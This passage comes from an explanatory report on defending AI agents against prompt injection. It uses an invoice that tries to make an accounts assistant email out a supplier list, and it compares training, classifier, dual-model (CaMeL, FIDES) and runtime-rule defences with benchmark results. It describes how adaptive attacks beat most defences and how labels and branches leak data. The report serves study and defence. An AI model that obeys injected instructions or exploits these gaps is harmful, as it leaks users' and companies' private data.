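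The method assumes that the application labels each source correctly. If the accounts assistant's software copies the invoice into the clerk's message, the supplier's text gets the clerk's rank, and the training then makes the model more likely to follow it. Attackers have also forged labels inside tool results to make their text look more privileged. An injection may avoid an obvious conflict by presenting its request as a step the user's task requires.

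OpenAI applied the instruction hierarchy to GPT-4o mini in 2024. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested that model with a hand-written attack that combined several known tricks. They scored its answers from 0 to 1. On two benchmarks, the model scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the attacker's tasks, about the same as the 0.71 and 0.73 it scored on ordinary tasks without an attack.

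This apparently complete failure may reflect an unfair test of the hierarchy. Jia and colleagues define a prompt as the instruction and the data joined together. If they sent both as one user message, the model had no difference in rank to act on. The result would then show what happens when an application doesn't label its sources, which is a realistic mistake but a different problem from a model failing to follow the labels.

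### Training on separated prompts

*StruQ* (2024) goes further by using a program called the front end to put the instruction and the data into different sections, separated by special tokens. The front end deletes those tokens from the data, so a supplier cannot write a false boundary into an invoice. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data section sometimes contains an injection and the correct answer ignores it.

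*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separation but changes the training. Each training input contains an injection and is paired with two responses, one that answers the real instruction and one that answers the injected instruction. *Preference optimisation* then adjusts the model to make the first response more likely relative to the second. A program can create these pairs by joining existing examples, without human labelling. In about 90% of the inputs, the injection is just another instruction added to the data. The injections in the other 10% imitate a finished answer followed by a new task.

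The front end sets where the data begins and ends, as a parameterised query does, but the fine-tuned model only learns not to follow instructions in the data section. Both methods assume that a model trained on simulated injections will also resist other injections.

*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that hand-written and optimised attacks almost never succeeded in SecAlign's original tests. However, Jia and colleagues found that the developers of StruQ and SecAlign had relied mainly on one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. Jia's team retested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with a wide range of injected tasks.

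| Version of the model | Score on ordinary tasks | Attacker's score, hand-written attack | Attacker's score, optimised attack | Attacker's score, optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The optimised attacks used the model's internal calculations to find wording that made the attacker's preferred answer more likely. The version in the last column also imitated the reserved tokens with similar ones that the front end didn't delete. These columns cover only 50 cases. On the second benchmark, which has 25 cases, the adaptive attack scored 0.88 against SecAlign.

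Both defences clearly help against the hand-written attack, but neither gives a guarantee. The supplier would have had little success with an injection copied from a website, but a good chance with one he could optimise. Optimising an attack this way requires a copy of the model, which is easy to get for Llama and normally impossible to get for a commercial model such as Claude. The fine-tuning that gave this protection also made both versions noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

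### Classifiers that screen the input

A classifier scores incoming text for how much it resembles an injection before the main model reads it, and the application blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Most injection classifiers are small language models fine-tuned on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. They rely on injections looking different from ordinary text, but the same request to transfer fifty dollars is harmless when it comes from the user and an attack when it is hidden in a document. Hines and colleagues give nearly the same example.

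Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen injection higher than a randomly chosen clean text. An AUC of 1.00 means that every injection scores higher than every clean text. But whether the detector flags a text depends on whether the score reaches a set threshold. Suppose that clean texts score up to 0.2, injections score between 0.3 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. The AUC is 1.00, but the injections that score below 0.5 still get through.

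Jia and colleagues found this problem with Attention Tracker, a detector that looks inside the model for signs that an injection has drawn attention away from the user's instruction. Its AUC was 1.00 on both benchmarks, yet it missed 69% of the injections on the harder one. Meta's PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on the easier benchmark and caught every injection, but it also flagged 89% of the clean texts. Adaptive attacks got past Attention Tracker in 96% of cases on the easier benchmark, where it had previously missed none, and in all cases on the harder one.

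When injections are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most of the pages a filter blocks are harmless. Khodayari and colleagues found roughly eight pages with injections in every million on the public web. A classifier that caught all eight but wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would also block about 10,000 harmless ones. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more injections through.

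### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested twelve defences from all these families (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Ten of the defences were meant to stop injections. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get harmful material from the model.

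The study's prompt-based defences included spotlighting and *prompt sandwiching*, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Its examples of training against injections were StruQ and MetaSecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. The four classifiers were Protect AI, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and a newer version of PromptGuard.

The remaining two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as caused by the untrusted text.

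The researchers attacked each defence by proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. They did this in four ways:

- **Gradients.** A program uses the target model's internal calculations to decide which words to change. The researchers used this method only against RPO and found it unreliable in general.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model receives a reward for each success and adjusts its own parameters to produce better attacks.
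- **Search.** A language model writes variations on the most promising attempts, while another scores them.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

At least one of these attacks had a success rate of 90% or more against ten of the twelve defences. The exceptions were PIGuard, at 71%, and Data Sentinel, where the attacking model made the target perform the wrong task with more than 80% accuracy. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it.

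The table gives results for two models on AgentDojo. The first figure in each pair is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard injection, and the second is the success rate of the search, which could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Defence | Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks on GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
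| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

The search usually succeeded quickly against Gemini. In the scenarios where it succeeded, it typically needed 13 attempts without a defence and 30 with Protect AI. Protect AI and PIGuard also stopped Gemini from completing almost half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do.

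GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, and the search's success rate against it never reached 90%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would change this, but they haven't shown it. Prompt-based defences offered no improvement over an undefended model on Gemini, but spotlighting reduced the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which contradicts the researchers' statement that such defences didn't help. Each figure comes from a single search, and they report large variation between runs, so the reduction could be partly due to chance. They also describe spotlighting as the use of delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues advised against, so the results are little guide to how well datamarking or encoding would work.

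Human participants did better than the search. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them might try a scenario that the search attempted once, but the best individual still succeeded in 75%.

The attackers' search used each classifier's score to adjust the text, whereas the supplier may never learn what happened to his invoice. He could get similar feedback by running a copy of the classifier himself, if it is publicly available, as Jia and colleagues did with PromptGuard.

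Nasr and colleagues still call classifiers "useful—but limited", because they block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. The study leaves out designs that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, because the attacks would be certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates resistance

AgentDojo's standard injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence (the first row of the table), but the search succeeded in three-quarters of the same scenarios. A developer who relied on the standard injection could have added any of the seven defences and reported an attack success rate of zero.

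A fixed test measures how many of the listed attacks work, but an attacker needs only one that works, and it need not be on the list. If a defence blocks 999 out of 1,000 listed wordings, the measured attack success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the remaining wording can use it every time.

The listed attacks also become less representative with age. Researchers usually collect them because they worked on earlier models, and developers then train new models or classifiers on the same attacks or similar ones. OpenAI has retired two of its injection tests because its recent models scored so nearly perfectly that the tests were no longer informative.

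An adaptive test can also overstate resistance, because the next attacker may be better. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it is secure. But a failed attack is stronger evidence of resistance when the attacker knew the defence and had time to work on it.

### What developers report now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes training against GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to generate attacks. This differs from training on a stored list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that image-recognition models gained meaningful resistance only from training that optimised new attacks as it proceeded, and only to the kinds of attack it used.

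Anthropic and OpenAI both report large improvements. Each row below compares two figures from the same test, but figures in different rows are not comparable.

| Test | How it counts success | What changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect injections from GPT-Red | Average per attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 3.77% → 0.21% |
| Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's card | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on | 27.0% → 8.5% |
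| Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's card for Opus 5 | At least one success in 15 attempts | Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 5.5% → 2.0% |
| Anthropic's test of browser agents | Average per attempt | Opus 4.8, safeguards off to on | 31.5% → 0.5% |

In the first row, Astra faced attacks from the system that had helped to train it. OpenAI's jailbreak tests included some attackers that it had kept out of training, but it doesn't report doing the same for injections. Direct attacks now succeed about 0.01% of the time in OpenAI's tests. TechRepublic puts the rate for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol at about 0.05%, which was already far below that model's rate for indirect ones.

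The Gray Swan result in OpenAI's card comes from an outside company, but the 1,810 attacks are a fixed set from contests that ended months before Astra's release. The fifteen attempts use these existing attacks without refining them against Astra. OpenAI's comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the safeguards.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, even though both come from Gray Swan and allow fifteen attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in Anthropic's, so the tests must differ somehow. A new model also does not always resist injections much better than the last. In the figures Schneier quotes from Anthropic's card, the success rate was 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against its successor, Sol.

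OpenAI also tested agents that came across a message board while browsing. Messages on the board told them to disclose private information or approve improper access, among other things. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is more impressive because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, but the test covers only one kind of situation.

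The browser results come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The 0.5% figure is for Opus 4.8 with extended thinking. Without extended thinking, and with safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. Opus 5 later had a perfect browser result too. An attacker wouldn't choose scenarios at random, but even if the 129 were a random sample of real attacks, a model that failed in 2.3% of cases would get through all of them without a failure about one time in twenty.

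Anthropic tested the newer Opus 5.5 for agentic safety in Claude Code and computer use without the extra safeguards it applies in production. These results are useful to companies that build their own agents, because they may not have those safeguards. Results with the safeguards on are closer to what users of Anthropic's own products would experience.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The NCSC reached a similar conclusion the same month. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic said that an adaptive attacker who succeeds even 1% of the time poses a meaningful risk. The same article reports that Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detection tool, Prompt Shields.

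These admissions are consistent with the large reductions developers report. Out of 1,000 attempts like those in the browser test, about 315 would succeed against Opus 4.8 without safeguards and about 5 with them. For a company with millions of users, that could prevent many thefts. But if the accounts assistant can still read the whole supplier list and email it to anyone, each attack that still succeeds can do as much damage as before.

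## Keeping untrusted text away from planning and tracking data

A model trained to resist injections still reads the invoice and can still use the email tool. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting reading and tool use between two models. A *privileged* model takes the user's request, plans the steps and calls tools, but never reads untrusted content. A *quarantined* model reads that content and has no tools. A *controller*, which is ordinary code, sits between them, runs the tools and stores the results in named variables. The privileged model sees the variables' names but not their contents.

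If the clerk asks the accounts assistant for a summary of the day's invoices, the work runs as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for today's invoices.
2. The controller fetches them and stores the text in a variable called *invoices*.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of *invoices*.
4. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the reply as *summary*.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show *summary* to the clerk.

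The hidden request for the supplier list reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot look up a record or send an email. The quarantined model might write a bad summary or copy the request into it, but the privileged model never reads the summary.

Willison lets the quarantined model pass the privileged model a choice from a fixed set of categories, provided the controller checks that the answer is one of them. The narrow types that Jacob and colleagues later tested work in a similar way. The quarantined model's other output must never reach the privileged model, even after several more steps, so one careless new feature can undo the separation. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use.

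### The right plan with the wrong address

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to send the supplier list to the company's auditor, whose address is in one of today's emails. The privileged model plans to fetch the emails, have the quarantined model find the address, fetch the list and send it. The hostile invoice, which is among those emails, cannot add a step to the plan, but it can cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The controller puts that address in the recipient field, so the supplier list goes to the attacker even though the plan matches the clerk's request.

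The Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes this flaw and proposes a replacement. Willison (2025) accepts the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and calls the replacement the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't rely on more AI.

The quarantined model can also leak whatever the plan gives it. In Dongol's formal model of the design, the attacker chooses the quarantined model's answer, and the answer may depend on everything in the query, including secrets. If the assistant gives the quarantined model an invoice and the company's confidential record on the supplier, then emails the comparison to the supplier, an injection can make the model copy the record into the comparison. The quarantined model needs no tools for this because the plan already includes the email.

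### CaMeL's plan and tags

The replacement, CaMeL (from "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the auditor's email, the program might be:

```
messages  = read_inbox("today")
address   = ask_quarantined("Find the auditor's address",
                            messages, answer_type=EmailAddress)
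suppliers = read_supplier_list()
send_email(to=address, attachment=suppliers)
```

The model writes this whole program before the system opens any email, so nothing in the inbox can add, remove or reorder a line. Software called an *interpreter* then runs the program and makes the tool calls.

On the second line, the quarantined model must return a value of the stated type, an email address. The type check would reject a paragraph of instructions but accept the attacker's address.

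The interpreter also tags each variable with its source and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags. CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data and don't themselves grant permission.

| Variable | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| *messages* | Today's inbox, where outsiders can write | Accounts staff |
| *address* | The quarantined model, working from *messages* | Accounts staff |
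| *suppliers* | The company's database | Accounts staff and the auditor |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, describes these policies as Python functions that run at call time because some of the facts they need may not exist earlier. A policy for the email tool might require every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment, regardless of the invoice's wording. The email goes out if the quarantined model found the auditor's real address. If it returned the attacker's, the check fails, and the interpreter can refuse the call or ask the clerk.

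The attacker can still influence anything the policy permits. For example, he could have the list sent to the wrong member of the accounts staff, or corrupt a figure in an email to someone entitled to receive it.

The separation also improves privacy. Because the privileged model sees only the clerk's request, the company that hosts it never receives the invoices. The quarantined model has an easier job, so a smaller model may be enough, possibly one running on the accounts department's own computers.

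Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, with no successful injections within its threat model, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Both figures are for OpenAI's o3. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

The loss of seven percentage points, which seems modest, depends on the tasks and on whether the policies are switched on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, which CaMeL's developers name as an important limitation.

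### Trust and reader labels

Microsoft's FIDES develops the tags into a more formal system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One says whether its source is trusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the system mixes two pieces of data, it works out the new labels by fixed rules:

*the mixture is trusted only if both parts are trusted*

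*readers of the mixture = readers of the first part ∩ readers of the second part*

Suppose the clerk, the finance manager and the supplier may read an invoice, and the clerk, the finance manager and the auditor may read the company's record on that supplier. Only the clerk and the finance manager may read a note that compares the two. The note is also untrusted because it draws on the untrusted invoice.

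FIDES applies the same rules to a model's output. It cannot determine which part of the context window shaped a particular sentence, so it treats the output as derived from everything in the window. A single untrusted email in the planning model's context would therefore make every later tool call untrusted.

To avoid this, FIDES hides data in variables, as Willison's design does, but only when showing the data would worsen the labels on the planning model's context. In a list of emails, for example, the model can read the trusted fields but sees variable names in place of the untrusted subjects and bodies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) likewise says that the dual-model design keeps the planning model's context clean, which leaves more room for flexible rules.

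Some plans depend on an email's contents. For those, FIDES can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the email contains a meeting request, and then reveal the answer to the planning model. The answer is still untrusted, but FIDES records its type in the label, so a policy can accept it because the untrusted text has contributed at most one bit.

### One allowed call and one refused

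For a tool that sends messages, FIDES can check that the choice of tool and the recipient are trusted, and that every recipient is allowed to read the contents. It permits the message body to be untrusted. The table applies these rules to two emails from the accounts assistant. In the second, an injection has corrupted the auditor's address.

| | Invoice summary for the finance manager | Supplier list for the auditor |
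|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | Trusted, based on the clerk's request | Trusted, based on the clerk's request |
| Recipient | Trusted, typed by the clerk | Untrusted, taken from an email |
| Who may read the contents | The clerk and the finance manager | Accounts staff and the auditor |
| Who would receive them | The finance manager | The attacker |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

The second call fails both checks. If the quarantined model had found the auditor's real address, the call would pass the reader check but still fail the trust check. FIDES would block an email that the CaMeL policy described above allows. The clerk could get the email sent by typing the address.

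The first call passes, but the summary may still be wrong. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the body to be trusted too, but then the assistant could never send a summary of an invoice.

The check on readers doesn't prevent injections by itself. Instructions injected into an invoice could still trigger an email, but only to people who are already allowed to read the contents.

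### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, running both on GPT-4o with and without the policy checks. Their injection counts exclude cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
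| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The checks stopped the injections in both agents, and hiding data in variables made it possible to complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. FIDES with checks completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four groups, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% without them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16, partly because o1 was better at working with variables.

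The zeros depend on how the researchers labeled the fields. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's injections used it, so the labels matched the attacks perfectly, which no company can count on. The result shows that the rules work when the labels are right. Because the rules don't depend on wording, a more persuasive injection in the same fields would also have failed.

### Six designs and what they give up

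Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, group these systems with other agent designs. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, so they ask what a more limited agent can do safely. They describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way of triggering a harmful action.

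| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Requests the developer didn't foresee, and any reasoning about results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Changing course partway; untrusted text can still alter the contents of a call |
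| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted value | Tasks that don't split into one small answer per document |
| Dual model | The planning model handles untrusted text only through variables | Plans that depend on the text itself; a quarantined model can still write a corrupted draft |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Looking at the results and deciding what else to do |
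| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that could have shaped the answer |

The last pattern addresses a different threat from the rest. For example, it protects a customer-service chatbot from a customer who asks about cars and slips in an instruction to offer a large discount, but it does not protect against malicious instructions in an invoice.

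Map-reduce suits some of the accounts department's work. To find this month's invoices in a folder, the assistant could use one model per file, each returning only yes or no. An attacker could get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could do the same by sending an actual invoice.

A fixed plan protects less when its tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. They also note that a model drafting an email can hide private data in characters that don't appear on screen. A user who reads the draft carefully may therefore still approve a leak.

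### Labels that are wrong from the start

All these designs assume that the system knows which text to trust. A company might label everything in its supplier database as trusted because only staff can log in to it. If suppliers fill in some fields through a web form, one of them could put an injection in its trading name, and the planning model would read it as trusted text. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. If a developer forgets to label an untrusted field, the system therefore trusts its contents and shows no error. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but the system would refuse more calls until someone had labelled everything.

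CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's message as trusted, but the clerk might paste the text of an invoice into it. The privileged model would then read the hidden instruction directly, with all its tools available. Willison described this weakness in 2023.

He also described the reverse, in which a quarantined model's summary might include an instruction for the clerk to copy a string of characters into an outside website. The string could contain encoded private data. The assistant itself would send nothing, so its checks on tool calls would not apply.

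### When the labels block useful work

Labels can only get stricter as data mix, unless a policy makes an exception. For example, the assistant writes the clerk's query about a discrepancy by comparing the invoice with the company's record, which the supplier isn't permitted to read. The email to the supplier inherits that restriction, so the check refuses it, even if it states only that the two totals differ. The company can write an exception for short standard queries, but somebody then has to decide how much each exception may reveal.

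Many of FIDES's failures on AgentDojo were refusals of this kind. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues regard these refusals as correct, because the system can't distinguish the instructions the user had in mind from an attacker's. In one Slack task, the planning model needlessly lowered its own trust label by listing the channels when the user had already named the right one.

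Hiding data can also leave the planning model to guess. In another banking task, the user asked for a password change if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the model the amounts and dates but hid the untrusted descriptions. The model decided a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the description, which was the evidence that mattered. AgentDojo still counted the task as completed, and the model broke no policy.

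### Leaks through the branch a plan takes

Suppose a plan tells the assistant to email one broker if the company's bank balance is above £50,000 and a different broker if it isn't. Both emails contain the same fixed sentence, which doesn't mention the balance, but whichever broker receives the email still learns something about the balance.

FIDES leaves this kind of leak open by design. It controls where data go but not what an observer can infer from the order or choice of tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, *noninterference*, under which nothing an outsider observes may depend on a secret. They rejected it because it would in practice forbid any call with publicly visible effects after a call that might have read a secret. Under that rule, for example, the accounts assistant could not email a supplier after looking up a confidential record.

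CaMeL does track some branches. If the balance decides whether the program sends an email, the interpreter treats the sending as secret and refuses it. Garby and colleagues found a gap in this protection, using an example that goes back to Fenton, an early researcher in the field. In the version below, a program starts with two public variables, A and B, both set to "yes".

| Instruction | Balance above £50,000 | Balance of £50,000 or less |
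|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above £50,000, set A to "no" | A becomes "no" and secret | A stays "yes" and public |
| If A is "yes", set B to "no" | Skipped, so B stays "yes" and public | B becomes "no" and stays public |
| If B is "yes", send a fixed email | The email goes out | No email |

The email goes out only when the balance is above £50,000, and B is labelled public in both cases, so the check passes. The tracking fails in the middle row, where a high balance makes the program leave B unchanged. B's value then depends on a secret, but the interpreter changes a variable's label only when it runs the instruction that sets the variable, and it skipped that instruction.

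Text in an invoice can't add these lines to CaMeL's plan, because the privileged model never reads the invoice. The leak can occur only if a legitimate plan happens to have this structure or a user pastes in hostile text. It is less dangerous than a corrupted address, but it means CaMeL's labels don't give a complete guarantee.

CaMeL has a second leak outside the interpreter, in the loop that reruns the program after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit. A single bit would matter little, but the loop doesn't track what each attempt reveals, so repeated attempts can extract the whole secret.

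Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including those a model writes while the agent runs, and checked the proof by computer. The guarantee does not cover what an attacker learns from whether a program finishes. Developers can raise the trust label on data, but only through an explicit instruction that a reviewer can find.

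Their agent resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks off. The two failures do not necessarily contradict the proof, which covers how labelled data move and not every goal an attacker might have. Banking is one of AgentDojo's four task groups, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the language would work for other tasks.

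### Tasks that change along the way

An agent that fixes its plan before reading anything can only do work it can plan in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this limits an email assistant very little, because untrusted text should rarely decide which actions it takes. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *AgentDyn*, giving examples such as a checkout page that requires the customer to log in first and a website that emails a one-time code. In both cases the agent has to follow a third party's instruction to do what the user wants.

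They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. About 20 meet Costa and colleagues' broader criterion, that the right actions or answer depend on what the agent reads. A program such as CaMeL's can handle some of those because its author can write "if the email asks for a meeting, add it to the calendar" in advance, but it can't include a step that nobody foresaw.

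AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, combined with injections to make 560 attack cases. Every task requires a change of plan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. The table shows some of the results. Its first four rows are for GPT-4o, and Meta SecAlign is a separately trained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

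| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter, which picks the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT, which allows checked changes to the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B. Its perfect resistance to attacks with these models is very weak evidence of security, because an agent that can't complete a task leaves an attacker little to hijack.

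The zero is at least partly due to the benchmark's design. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan cannot complete, and they told every agent to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, although CaMeL can get past a refusal by asking. AgentDyn therefore certainly makes fixed plans look worse than they are, while AgentDojo probably makes them look better. Neither benchmark measures what share of a company's own work needs a change of plan. That share is probably smaller for an accounts department than for someone who shops on unfamiliar websites, because processing invoices is repetitive.

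DRIFT's result suggests that an agent can recover some flexibility while keeping most of its protection, though DRIFT still completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. This result needs caution because some of the AgentDyn researchers also developed DRIFT, and AgentDyn used a fixed style of attack that it describes as relatively weak against the latest models. Meta SecAlign's 9% needs even more caution, since Nasr and colleagues had already broken that defence with adaptive attacks.

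Several projects in 2026 have tried to make the dual-model designs more practical. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) covers multi-agent systems, where an injection stored in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to the others. The paper predicts that the performance penalty of CaMeL's approach will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems likely for tasks where the hard part is writing a good program, but even a better model can't plan for a login page it has no information about.

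*CaMeLoT* keeps CaMeL's plan and adds *static verification*, which checks the program before it runs. CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it might detect a forbidden step only after completing the earlier ones. CaMeLoT's rules use temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, and can also require that a step eventually happen.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the dual-model design to agents that operate a graphical interface. A screen can be in so many states that writing policies by hand becomes a bottleneck, and according to the paper, there is no known way to derive them automatically. The design therefore omits CaMeL's security policies. It instead restricts how the planning model can call the quarantined model and adds some redundancy to the quarantined side. An injection still can't rewrite the plan, but without a policy on the data, the system relies more on the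 quarantined model answering correctly.

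## Rules and human approval for each tool call

To use CaMeL or FIDES, a company has to rebuild its agent. It can instead keep the agent largely unchanged and put a runtime monitor between the model and its tools. The monitor checks each tool call against a list of rules, then runs or refuses it. A schema describes every call that a tool can accept, whereas these rules can be limited to the calls that one task needs.

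The idea is much older than agents. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, J. P. Anderson described a *reference monitor* that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. Narisetty and colleagues apply his three requirements to agents: the system must consult the monitor every time, attackers must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify.

A company can break the first requirement without noticing. A rule on the accounts assistant's email tool doesn't stop it from sending email if it can also do so by running a system command. Dongol points out that even showing the user a reply can have effects the attacker sees, for example if the screen loads an image, which is how EchoLeak got data out. The second requirement means the agent must not be able to edit its own rules, as a coding agent could if they were stored in the project it was working on. The third favours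 a short program over a language model as the judge, because nobody can check how a language model will respond to every possible invoice.

### A rule for one email

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor whose rules name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. Suppose the clerk asks the accounts assistant to query the VAT on an invoice, and the company's records give billing@supplier.example as the supplier's address. A rule in Progent's style might be:

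```
allow send_email
  when { to == "billing@supplier.example"
         and attachments.length == 0 }
  fallback: return "Not allowed. Continue with the clerk's task."
```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. By default, it returns an error message when it blocks a call, so the agent can continue the rest of the task.

| Call from the accounts assistant | Result |
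|---|---|
| A question about VAT, sent to the billing address | Allowed |
| The supplier list, sent to another address | Refused because of the recipient |
| The supplier list, attached to an email to the billing address | Refused because of the attachment |
| The supplier list, typed into an email to the billing address | Allowed |

The rule lets the last email through because it doesn't check the body. The company could require the body to match a standard sentence, but the assistant could then ask only questions that somebody had written in advance.

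### Rules that change during a task

Writing such rules by hand for every request is impractical, so Progent has a language model generate them from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. For some tasks, the agent can find out what is required only after it starts work. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email.

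| What the agent has just read | Proposed change to the rules | Progent's response |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for that email | Sets the starting rules |
| The to-do list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Also allow reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting | Asks for approval |
| The user's Slack name | Allow posts only to that name | Applies the change |
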